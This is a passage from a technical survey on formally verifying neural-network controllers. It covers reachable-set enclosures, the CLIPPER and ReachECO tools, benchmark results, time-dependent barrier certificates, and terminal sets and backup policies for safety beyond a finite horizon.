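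The simplest enclosing sets are boxes, which give each state variable an interval. Interval arithmetic propagates a box through the network one layer at a time. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], then 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 2.5], so a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) has an output in [0, 2.5].

### Between the sampling instants

In continuous time, the verifier also has to cover the states between one command and the next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses two enclosures. One contains the states at the next sampling instant and serves as the start of the next step. The other contains every state visited on the way, and the verifier checks it against the forbidden states.

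Suppose a car starts in the first 0.2 m of a track at 10 to 11 m/s and holds a braking command of 1 to 2 m/s² for 0.1 s. It ends between 0.99 and 1.295 m. If the stretch from 0.5 to 0.7 m is forbidden, every trajectory crosses it, but neither the set of starting positions nor the set of final positions overlaps it. The enclosure of the whole step, [0, 1.3] m, does overlap it, so checking that enclosure reveals the violation.

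For nonlinear dynamics, a tool can choose a candidate box B around the current set X̂ and check that X̂ + [0, δ]·f(B, u) lies inside B for every command u in U_k. If so, no trajectory can leave B during the step.

### Forgetting that the action depends on the state

Boxes are easy to compute with, but they can be very loose. Take the one-dimensional loop

x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x),  starting from [0, 1],

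where x⁺ is the next state and ReLU(x) is the action of a network with a single neuron. For x ≥ 0 the update halves the state.

| Step | True set | Interval enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | [−1.5, 1] |

In the first step, interval arithmetic bounds the action by [0, 1], so the update subtracts between 0 and 0.5 from a state between 0 and 1, which gives [−0.5, 1]. The lower end, −0.5, combines the state 0 with the action 1. The network never outputs that action in that state, but interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as independent. The same error occurs in the second step, which starts from the enlarged set.

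After k steps the enclosure is [−k/2, 1], while the true set is [0, 2⁻ᵏ]. If states below −1.2 are forbidden, the verifier can prove safety for two steps but raises a false alarm at the third. So a method that works over a short horizon can fail over a longer one, even though the true set is shrinking. The enclosure can also grow exponentially. With x in place of ReLU(x), its width grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, which is a factor of about 3,300 after 20 steps.

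One remedy is to split the initial set. With ten equal pieces, the intervals after one step cover [−0.05, 0.55], close to the true [0, 0.5]. But ten pieces along each of six state variables make a million boxes, and the error still grows within each one.

The better remedy is to keep the link between state and action in symbols. Write the initial state as x = 0.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. On [0, 1] the ReLU changes nothing, so the action is also 0.5 + 0.5a, and

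x⁺ = (0.5 + 0.5a) − 0.5·(0.5 + 0.5a) = 0.25 + 0.25a.

This gives exactly [0, 0.5]. The subtraction works because both terms contain the same symbol a. Repeating the subtraction gives the true set at every later step.

Boxes also cannot represent dependencies between state variables. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45° at each step, the smallest axis-aligned box around it after one step is √2 times as wide. Repeating this at each step makes the enclosure 16 times as wide after eight steps, even though the true square is back where it started. This is called the wrapping effect, and it matters for vehicles because their direction of travel turns with their heading.

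### What each family of tools keeps

On [0, 1] the neuron was easy to handle because its kink lies at the edge of the interval. If the loop starts from [−1, 1] instead, the true set after one step is [−1, 0.5], and most methods have to replace the ReLU with something simpler.

| Method | What replaces ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] | Enclosure after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Any number from 0 to 1 | [−1.5, 1] |
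| Zonotope | 0.5x + e, with e from 0 to 0.5 | [−1, 0.75] |
| Quadratic polynomial with an error term | 0.5x + 0.5x² + e, with e from 0 to 0.125 | [−1.0625, 0.5] |
| Two linear bounds | Anything between x and 0.5x + 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| Mixed-integer constraints | Nothing, the ReLU stays exact | [−1, 0.5] |

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time plus an interval for the error. It keeps curved relations between the starting state, the current state and the action. Terms above the chosen degree go into the error interval, which does not keep these relations and tends to grow from step to step. Sasaki and colleagues describe two tools that use Taylor models for the dynamics. For the network, JuliaReach uses zonotopes and CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds.

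A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor (like a in the example above) between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the factors, so it can describe curved and non-convex sets. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the dynamics.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, give an example of what the shared factors preserve. A command has the components u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂, and one of the state variables after one second is

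x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂.

x₂ ranges from −0.3 to 1.7 over all permitted commands. But if u₁ = 0, α₁ = 1 and x₂ is exactly 1.7, whatever u₂ is. An interval for x₂ would lose this dependence on the command. Kochdumper and colleagues use this dependence in a safety filter that works out which commands avoid the forbidden sets, including sets that change with time, and applies the safe command closest to the one the learned policy proposed. Disturbances and approximation errors have separate factors that are not linked to the command, and the filter has to allow for every value of these factors.

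Linear bound propagation encloses the output of a network between two linear functions of its input. It keeps only the linear part of each relation, but it takes little computation, and a graphics processor can bound many neurons at once, so it can handle much larger networks than the other methods. The lower line for a ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1, and tools search for the best slope because it affects how tight the enclosure is. In the example, slope 0 would give [−1, 1] instead of [−1, 0.5]. The tool immrax uses linear bounds for the network and intervals or polytopes (regions with flat faces) for the state.

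Mixed-integer encodings keep the network exact. For a neuron with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, they introduce a variable b that is either 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

If b = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if b = 0, they force y = 0. The only looseness comes from enclosing the dynamics between piecewise-linear functions. But the solver may have to try every combination of the binary variables, and the encoding does not work for smooth activations such as tanh. Akinwande and colleagues report that on the 500-neuron car model from the first section, the mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify took 66 minutes and four and a half hours respectively, while CORA took 13 seconds.

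### CLIPPER and the unrolled loop

Akinwande and colleagues published their tool CLIPPER, which combines the speed of linear bounds with the systematic search of mixed-integer solvers, in September 2026. As in the steps above, the forbidden states can differ at each time step.

CLIPPER unrolls the closed loop over the horizon into one graph. For 50 steps, the graph contains 50 copies of the network and 50 copies of the dynamics, chained through the states x₁ to x₅₀. Its inputs are the initial state and the 50 disturbances. A method for bounding a deep network can then bound the whole closed loop, and a linear bound on x₅₀ can be written directly in terms of x₀.

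Standard bounding software covers common functions of one variable, such as the activations, but not terms like x₄ cos x₃, in which speed and heading interact. CLIPPER lays a grid over the range of the variables and stores a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at each grid point p, chosen so that interpolating between them encloses the term. It then replaces each interpolated surface by a single linear function. For the lower one it can choose any slope a and set the offset to

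b = min over grid points p of (L(p) − a·p).

The linear function a·x + b then lies below L at every grid point, so it also lies below the interpolation between them. Every slope gives a sound bound, so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes by gradient descent.

On [−1, 1] with grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the upper values 1, 0, 1 and the lower values 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 enclose the term x². With slope 0, the linear bounds are −0.25 and 1, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 0, the right half has the bounds x − 0.25 and x, and the gap shrinks to 0.25.

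The analysis first computes a box enclosing the reachable states at each step in turn, which is fast but loses the dependencies between states at different steps. If the box at some step overlaps the forbidden states, a slower analysis bounds the state at that step by linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances. The slower analysis still needs the boxes, because each linear bound on a neuron or a dynamics term is valid only over a known range, which the boxes provide.

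If the slower analysis also fails, CLIPPER uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards any part it proves safe, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and otherwise splits the part again. Every trajectory belongs to at least one part, so proving all the parts safe proves the loop safe.

A split either divides the range of a state variable at some step, which tightens the bounds on the dynamics there and narrows the input to the network, or fixes whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound and chooses the one with the largest estimated improvement.

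Ordinary network verifiers also split neurons or the input (here, the initial state), but they have no equivalent of splitting a state in the middle of the horizon. Compared with splitting only the initial state, splitting later states as well made the final enclosure 1.4 times smaller on the car model and 1.7 times smaller on a spacecraft attitude problem, with 96 parts in each case. It also took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

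On the benchmark problems, CLIPPER never split a neuron. In its first analysis of the car model, only 7 of the 500 neurons could have inputs of either sign, so nearly all the looseness came from the dynamics. The billions of regions that 500 neurons can create in principle hardly matter when the initial set is small. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well CLIPPER would search over the neurons of a larger network.

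Akinwande and colleagues also tried a harder case, an emergency braking system whose network reads images. Earlier work had divided the system's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with a simple argument about stopping distances, and left 2,752 undecided after 120 hours of GPU time.

### Results on twelve instances

The main comparison uses 12 instances from the ARCH-COMP 2025 benchmarks, converted to discrete time. The table gives the running time in seconds, with a dash where the tool failed or its result was too imprecise. For instances marked "false", the system violates the specification, so the time covers only computing the enclosure.

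| Instance | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | – | 10.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | – | 6.1 |
| TORA 2 (false) | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| TORA 3 (false) | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| Unicycle (the car model) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Single pendulum (false) | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
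| Airplane (false) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | – | 61.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 2.4 | 20.0 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

Four of the twelve instances are marked false. CLIPPER computed enclosures for all four and certified six of the other eight. CORA handled eight of the twelve instances, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. No other tool succeeded on the two instances that CLIPPER did not certify.

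CORA was 3 to 14 times faster than CLIPPER on the car model and the two navigation tasks, where the vehicle's heading rotates the set of possible positions. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set, but CLIPPER reports axis-aligned boxes, which suffer from the wrapping effect, so it has to split more to compensate. CORA also produced the smallest final enclosure on six instances, against two for CLIPPER. It did worse on larger problems, failing on the airplane and on attitude control. CROWN-Reach was slightly faster than CLIPPER on attitude control.

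CLIPPER's lead is on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP problems, which are originally posed in continuous time. The competing tools therefore ran outside their usual setting, and Akinwande and colleagues had to modify the source code of CROWN-Reach to make it work in discrete time. In the competition itself, CROWN-Reach proved the cruise-control benchmark in 2.5 s (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Two tools also proved the quadrotor benchmark, which none could handle in discrete time. CORA took 30 s, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

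### A constraint that begins after half a second

The single pendulum has a constraint that holds only in a time window. A motor at the pivot of an inverted pendulum applies a torque, which a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons updates every 0.05 s. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be falling further at up to 0.2 radians per second. The specification is

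0 ≤ θ(t) ≤ 1 for all t from 0.5 to 1 s,

where θ is the angle from upright. Almost every permitted start has θ > 1, which is allowed because the constraint isn't yet in force. In discrete time, A(k) is empty for steps 0 to 9 and contains all angles outside [0, 1] for steps 10 to 20. A test that dropped the time coordinate would always raise an alarm.

Four of the five tools in the 2025 competition proved this specification. CROWN-Reach took 0.6 s and CORA 3.8 s. JuliaReach split the initial set into 12 boxes and took 11 s, while NNV split it into 1,400 and took 99 s. The fifth tool, immrax, found a violation because it models a network that updates the torque continuously instead of every 0.05 s. The specification is also false in the discrete-time version by Akinwande and colleagues.

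So the same pendulum and network are safe in one model and unsafe in two others. The discrete version replaces the motion within each step by a straight line (Euler's method), and a rough calculation shows that this can change the result. From the worst start, the pendulum would reach 1.275 radians after 0.5 s without deceleration, so the controller has to reduce the angle by 0.275 radians. In continuous time, a constant deceleration of 2.2 rad/s² is enough. With ten Euler steps, the deceleration affects the angle only from the second step on, so it has to be 2.44 rad/s². Any deceleration between these values satisfies the specification in continuous time but violates it in the discrete model.

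The difference is larger for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it. For the instances TORA 2 and 3, competition tools proved that the cart reaches its goal region in continuous time, but this is false in discrete time. The cart has no friction, so without control it would keep swinging with the same amplitude. Euler's method with the stated step of 0.5 s roughly triples that amplitude in ten steps.

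The certificate for TORA 1 is puzzling for the same reason. The specification requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2, and the paper states a step of 1 s. Under the published update rule, a cart that starts in the middle of the initial set reaches position −2.65 after three steps, whatever the controller does. The experiments presumably used a shorter step for this instance.

The airplane specification is false in continuous time too. JuliaReach found an initial state from which the airplane leaves its permitted corridor within seven control periods.

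### Progress since 2025

The 2026 competition ran four tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time falling from 232 to 66 s for TORA 1 and from 40 to 14 minutes for a double pendulum. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved in both years. Its speed limit rises with the distance from the target, and both competition reports attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear constraint. The initial set also leaves little margin, because the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 and the limit at the nearest permitted starting position is 0.403. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2 per cent therefore fails at the start. When the range of initial velocities was halved, JuliaReach proved the specification in 7 s.

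Each control step adds some looseness to the enclosure, so frequent steps also cause trouble. In the cart-pole benchmark, a network has to hold a pole almost exactly upright from 8 to 10 s after the start, acting every 0.02 s, for a total of 500 steps. CORA succeeded only with an initial set shrunk to 40 per cent of its original width in each of the four state variables, or about 2.6 per cent of its original volume.

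How a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. The two navigation instances have the same dynamics and networks of the same size. The first network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the second was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. In the 2025 competition, CORA took 423 s to verify the first instance and 2 s to verify the second. JuliaReach, NNV and immrax could verify only the second.

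### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the network, but that changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures. Blocking the last action before the violation may not help, since by then every action may lead to a collision. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues published ReachECO, a method that uses the failed analysis to find where the controller must change.

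ReachECO works with controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and output one fixed action in each. The tested controllers are trained by gradient descent but reduce to circuits of lookup tables. ReachECO splits each enclosing box along the cell boundaries so that every piece has a single known action, and forward analysis does not have to bound a network output.

The method also keeps a losing set, which contains states from which it has already shown that violation is unavoidable. At first, this may be just the forbidden set. An action is acceptable for a box if

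- the enclosure of the motion until the next command contains no forbidden state, and
- the enclosure of the states at the next command contains no state in the losing set.

If the controller's action fails this test for a box at step 7, ReachECO tries other actions for that box. If none is acceptable, it goes back to the box's predecessor at step 6 and looks for a plan that is safe for two steps. If that fails, it goes back to step 5 and looks for a three-step plan, and so on. A plan has to name an acceptable action for its first box and for every box that can follow before the plan ends.

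Plans for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the plans and stays close to the original policy. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. The repair is a small additional circuit that corrects the output only inside the changed cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always stops and that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the certified horizon. They also prove that, with an exhaustive search over actions, it finds a repair whenever the enclosures are tight enough to certify one. The last guarantee is mostly theoretical, because an exhaustive search usually takes too much computation.

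The main experiment is a cruise-control task with two state variables, the distance to a car ahead and the speed relative to it. The car ahead drives at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and raised their mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. In each case the enclosure eventually stopped growing, which proves safety for all time, not just up to T.

Repair is much faster when the losing set is known in advance. For initial distances up to 30, it took 163 s on average when the losing set contained only the forbidden states, 29 s when the method enlarged the set during repair, and 3 s when the method had the exact set from the start. For distances up to 100, with only the forbidden set given and full braking as the only alternative action, repair took 19 s and changed about 13 per cent of the policy. Two methods based on supervised retraining also reached a certificate,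 but they needed the exact losing set and changed 48 and 97 per cent of the policy. A third method, which fine-tuned the controller without the losing set, never produced a controller that was safe in every test run.

In a driving task, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s and certified the new controller, giving it a proof that the original lacked. Simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare real failure or only a false alarm caused by loose enclosures.

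ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft docking task. These were its own cell-based controllers, so the competition's docking network remains unverified. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

The cells make the controller discontinuous, so the result about continuous policies and obstacles does not apply to these repairs. But a sensor error near a cell boundary can make the controller select the wrong action, as with any discontinuous policy. The enclosures between commands are rather coarse, and Kresse and colleagues had to derive them separately for each task. All the test systems have few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a violation has to be prevented many steps in advance. At initial distances up to 100, when only the forbidden set was given, plans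 had to extend at least 11 steps ahead, too many for a search over 11 possible actions.

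## Time-dependent barrier certificates and safety after the horizon

Enclosure methods bound the closed loop's reachable states one step at a time, and each step adds some overestimation. A barrier certificate proves safety without computing trajectories. It is a function that is negative at every permitted initial state, is at least zero on the boundary of the violation region, and never increases along any trajectory. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 to prove safety over unlimited time. For a finite horizon, the function may also depend on time.

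### The three conditions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems*, define a time-dependent barrier certificate as a continuously differentiable function v(x, t) with three properties:

1. v(x, 0) < 0 for every x in X_init.
2. v(x, t) ≥ 0 for every x on the edge of the allowed region and every t from 0 to T.
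3. v_t + ∇v·f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every allowed x, every permitted disturbance d and every t from 0 to T.

Here f is the closed-loop dynamics, with the policy inserted, and the left-hand side of condition 3 is the rate at which v changes along a trajectory. Li and colleagues count states with h(x) = 0 as forbidden, which is slightly stricter than the convention used so far.

To see why these conditions imply safety, suppose a trajectory leaves the allowed region by time T. By condition 1, v starts negative. Since the trajectory is continuous, it must first reach the region's edge at some time τ, where v is at least zero by condition 2. But the trajectory was in the allowed region until τ, so by condition 3 v has not increased and is still negative at τ. This contradicts condition 2, so no trajectory leaves the region by time T.

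The same argument shows that v < 0 at every pair in R, the set of state-time pairs that the closed loop can reach. The certificate therefore encloses R without requiring a solution of the differential equation. If the constraint changes over time, replacing condition 2 with v ≥ 0 at every forbidden pair (x, t) is enough.

### A system that is safe only for a while

Take the system ẋ = x, with starts |x| ≤ 0.1 and the allowed region |x| < 1. Every trajectory is x₀eᵗ, so all starts except zero eventually leave. For the horizon T = 2, a certificate is

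v(x, t) = x²e^(−2t) − 0.015.

The barrier function's largest value over the initial states at t = 0 is 0.01 − 0.015 = −0.005. Its smallest value on the boundary, where x² = 1, is e⁻⁴ − 0.015 ≈ 0.003. Its rate of change along trajectories is −2x²e^(−2t) + 2x·x·e^(−2t) = 0. The function therefore satisfies all three barrier conditions.

The certificate is zero where |x| = 0.122eᵗ. This boundary moves outward as fast as the trajectories do, so none can reach it from inside. At t = 2 the boundary is at |x| = 0.905, still inside the allowed region.

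If a constant c replaces 0.015, the conditions become 0.01 < c ≤ e^(−2T). Such a c exists exactly when T is below ln 10 ≈ 2.303. For longer horizons no certificate of any form exists, because the trajectory from 0.1 reaches 1 at t = ln 10.

Any certificate for this system must depend on time, even for a very short horizon. If v depended only on x, the three conditions would not involve T, so they would prove that the system is safe forever, which is false. Condition 3 would also become v′(x)·x ≤ 0, so v could not increase between 0.1 and 1, but v must be negative at 0.1 and at least zero at 1.

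### Every safe system has a certificate

Li and colleagues prove the converse as well, that a time-dependent certificate exists whenever the system is safe up to T. They assume that

- the initial set is closed and bounded,
- the allowed region is open and bounded, and h is locally Lipschitz,
- the dynamics have the form f₁(x) + f₂(x)d and are locally Lipschitz in x,
- the disturbance d takes values in a closed, bounded and convex set.

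A closed loop with a standard network policy satisfies the conditions on the dynamics if the policy acts continuously in time and the disturbance enters linearly. It does not satisfy them if the policy has jumps or holds each command between samples.

The proof starts from the value function V(x, t), the worst value of h from t to T under the worst disturbance. If the system is safe, V meets every condition for a certificate except smoothness, since it can have kinks. V(x, 0) is negative at every initial state, and because the initial set is closed and bounded, there is a δ > 0 with V(x, 0) ≤ −δ on all of it. V is never below h, so it is at least zero on the edge. By the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, V does not rise along trajectories wherever it is differentiable.

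A known smoothing theorem supplies, for any ε > 0, a smooth function w that differs from V by at most ε and rises along trajectories at a rate of at most ε. This small rise violates condition 3, so Li and colleagues add a downward slope in time and shift the result up:

v(x, t) = w(x, t) − 2εt + 2(T + 1)ε.

The slope changes the rate of increase from at most ε to at most −ε, which gives condition 3. The shift exceeds the slope's total effect by at least 2ε, so v ≥ V + ε everywhere, which gives condition 2. At the start, v is at most −δ + (2T + 3)ε. Choosing ε below δ/(2(2T + 3)) keeps this below −δ/2, which gives condition 1.

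For example, if a car keeps at least 5 cm away from every obstacle over 5 s, then δ = 0.05 and ε must be below 0.0019, which means the smooth function must stay within 1.9 mm of V. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but gives no formula for it and no limit on its complexity. Constructing the function also requires V, which the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) raises a similar objection to time-varying barrier functions in general, because constructing them is complicated and requires a reachable set.

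Over unlimited time, a safe system may have no continuous time-independent certificate, even if its dynamics are smooth. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022) gives an example and shows that time-varying certificates exist for safe systems under mild conditions. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves that a time-independent certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe when its dynamics change slightly.

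### Searching among polynomials

In practice, engineers fix a family of functions and search it for one that satisfies the three conditions. If polynomials describe the dynamics and the sets, the family can be all polynomials up to some degree. The search then uses the fact that a sum of squares is never negative.

For ẋ = x, try v = (1 − 2t)x² − 0.015 with T = 0.49. Its rate of change along trajectories is −4tx², and

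4tx² = (4/T)·[x²·t(T − t) + (tx)²].

Because x² and (tx)² are squares and t(T − t) is not negative between 0 and T, the identity proves condition 3 for all states and times. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, finds such identities and can choose the coefficients of v at the same time.

The degree limits what the search can prove. Among certificates of the form p(t)x² − c, a linear p works only for horizons below 0.495, and a quadratic p only for horizons below 0.98. Higher degrees allow horizons as close to ln 10 as desired, because polynomials can approximate e^(−2t). But the number of coefficients grows quickly. A polynomial of degree 6 in time and six state variables has 1,716 coefficients, and one in time and twelve state variables has 27,132.

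*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that this kind of search is complete for a class of systems with random noise, where the goal is to certify that the probability of leaving the allowed region before T is at most a given threshold. If the dynamics are polynomial, the noise acts in every direction, the sets meet standard conditions, and the true probability is strictly below the threshold from every starting state, then some finite degree yields a certificate. A failed search at one degree is inconclusive, because a higher degree might succeed.

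A neural-network controller is usually not a polynomial, so to use this method, an engineer has to approximate the network with a polynomial, bound the approximation error, and treat that error as a disturbance.

### Neural certificates and their checkers

A neural network can also serve as the certificate. The usual procedure alternates between training the network and checking it, as in the earlier proofs of error bounds for learned value functions. Once the checker proves that no state in the region violates the conditions, the network is a valid certificate.

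Checking the barrier conditions is the bottleneck in certifying safety. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods rely on SMT solvers, which perform poorly on deep networks. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues instead check the conditions using branch-and-bound on a GPU. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) avoids this check by learning from sampled trajectories, which gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof.

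Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and verification. Their training passes sets of states through the network and penalises the worst value that the enclosure allows, so a training loss of exactly zero proves that the certificate is valid. The function must decrease along trajectories where it equals zero, but it need not decrease elsewhere. This is enough to stop a trajectory from crossing from negative to positive values. To check this condition, the method repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts where the network cannot be zero.

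Set-based training succeeded in every run on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten randomly initialised networks trained for each system. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, succeeded in every run on ten of the systems. On a linear system with eight state variables, FOSSIL took 47.7 s on average and succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, while set-based training took 1.0 s. FOSSIL was faster on one two-dimensional system, taking 0.1 s compared with 19 s for set-based training. The certificates were small networks with at most ten neurons per layer.

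None of these 13 systems contains a neural controller, and the certificates do not depend on time. The method could in principle produce time-dependent certificates by treating time as an extra state variable with rate 1, but the paper does not test this.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a neural controller already has a neural certificate and that a new obstacle then appears. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the certificate, using linear programming. If that fails, it adjusts the controller and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box.

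When a trajectory enters or leaves the box, the bound on how much a certificate can change in one step must also hold between the two certificates. In this discrete-time setting, a certificate value B may become at most λB after one step, for some λ between 0 and 1, so a negative value can rise towards zero but not above it. For each crossing, the highest value just after it must not exceed λ times the lowest value just before it. Lv and colleagues use reachability analysis to find the states where crossings happen, so the certificate does not entirely replace enclosures.

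On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers received 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals. These certificates are also independent of time, so they prove safety for as long as the system runs but cannot exist for a closed loop that is safe only up to T.

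### When the horizon ends too early

A proof of safety up to T, by any method, does not guarantee safety afterwards. The policy from the earlier braking example brakes at 0.5, although the car could brake at 1. The car starts 0.7 m from the wall at 1 m/s. For T = 0.8, the policy's value is −0.7 + 0.8 − 0.16 = −0.06, so it passes. For T = 1, the value is −0.7 + 1 − 0.25 = 0.05, so it fails, because the car hits the wall after about 0.90 s.

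The proof for the 0.8 s horizon is correct. At 0.8 s the car is still 6 cm from the wall, but it is moving at 0.6 m/s and would need 18 cm to stop even with full braking. The collision has been unavoidable since 0.45 s.

The test becomes stricter as the horizon grows. For a car moving at 1 m/s, the policy passes if the car is at least the following distance from the wall.

| Horizon | Smallest distance that passes |
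|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.44 m |
| 0.8 s | 0.64 m |
| 1 s | 0.75 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.94 m |
| 2 s | 1.00 m |
| 5 s | 1.00 m |

After 2 s the car has stopped, and a longer horizon no longer changes the result. This suggests that one remedy is to extend the horizon until V stops changing. If the constraint and the dynamics do not depend on time, each backward step applies the same update to V. Once one step leaves V unchanged at every state, all later steps do too, so the result holds for unlimited time.

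V has to settle over a whole region that the trajectories do not leave, not only at the starting state. If a car drives away from one obstacle towards another, V at its starting state stays constant until the horizon is long enough for the car to get closer to the second obstacle than it was to the first. In the braking example, a region with speeds up to 1 m/s needs a horizon of 2 s, and one with speeds up to 30 m/s needs 60 s. For ẋ = x, where V(x, 0) = |x|e^T − 1, V never settles. On a grid, V can also change too slowly for the change to be detected.

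### Ending in a set that the system never leaves

The horizon can be shorter if the proof also checks the final state. A terminal set B contains only allowed states, and the closed loop never leaves B once it is inside. If the system is safe up to T and the slice R(T) lies in B, the system is safe forever. For the braking policy, B can be the set of states in which the car is stationary in front of the wall. The start at 0.7 m then fails the test for T = 0.8 because the car is still moving at that time.

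Terminal sets suit neural controllers because they limit how long a tool has to follow the system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, notes that tools for closed loops with neural networks are limited to finite horizons because their errors compound from step to step. With a terminal set, the enclosure only has to stay tight until the system enters the set. Another argument, such as a time-independent barrier certificate, covers all later times. If the constraint moves, the terminal set B must keep satisfying it after the system enters, which requires some knowledge of how the constraint will move after T.

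If B is large enough to contain all the starting states, one control cycle is a long enough horizon. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer use this for a car following another on a highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). Their set contains the states in which the follower would stop at least one car length behind the leader if both braked now, the follower with its guaranteed minimum force and the leader with its maximum. They proved with a theorem prover that a controller that preserves this condition until its next decision never causes a collision, however long the trip.

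They then found that a trained network does not preserve it. The analysis returned 14,917 regions of states with an unsafe action. With the network in control, 99.6 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs with a hard-braking leader ended in a crash. There were no crashes when a monitor replaced each unsafe command with braking.

The team trained a second network with leaders that often braked suddenly. This network had no crashes in 1,000 such runs, but the analysis still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking leader. In 40 of those cases even an emergency stop led to a crash, which Prebet and colleagues attribute to the simulator's coarse time steps, but the rest were failures that the random tests had missed.

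### Checking again while the system runs

Another option is to repeat a short proof during operation. Suppose the car's computer continually checks the next 0.8 s. The check first fails after 0.10 s, when the collision comes within its range. This is early enough, because full braking can still prevent the crash until 0.45 s. If the check covers only the next 0.4 s, it first fails after 0.50 s, which is too late.

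Repeated checking therefore works only if the horizon is longer than the time the system needs to reach safety plus the time the check takes to compute. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) applies this idea to neural certificates while the system runs. A failed check only provides a warning, so the system still needs a safe alternative at that moment.

An alternative is to use a backup policy. Before carrying out a new command from the learned policy, the controller checks whether the backup could still bring the system from the next state into a terminal set without a violation. If it could, the controller carries out the command; otherwise, it follows the backup it checked one step earlier, which is still valid. By induction, the system always has a safe backup to follow if it had one at the start, so the learned policy itself does not need to be proven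 safe.

### Learning a backup that arrives safely

The backup policy is the weak point. A simple hand-designed one can keep the system safe only if it takes over in one of a small set of states, which leaves the learned policy little freedom to choose its actions. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to be the backup.

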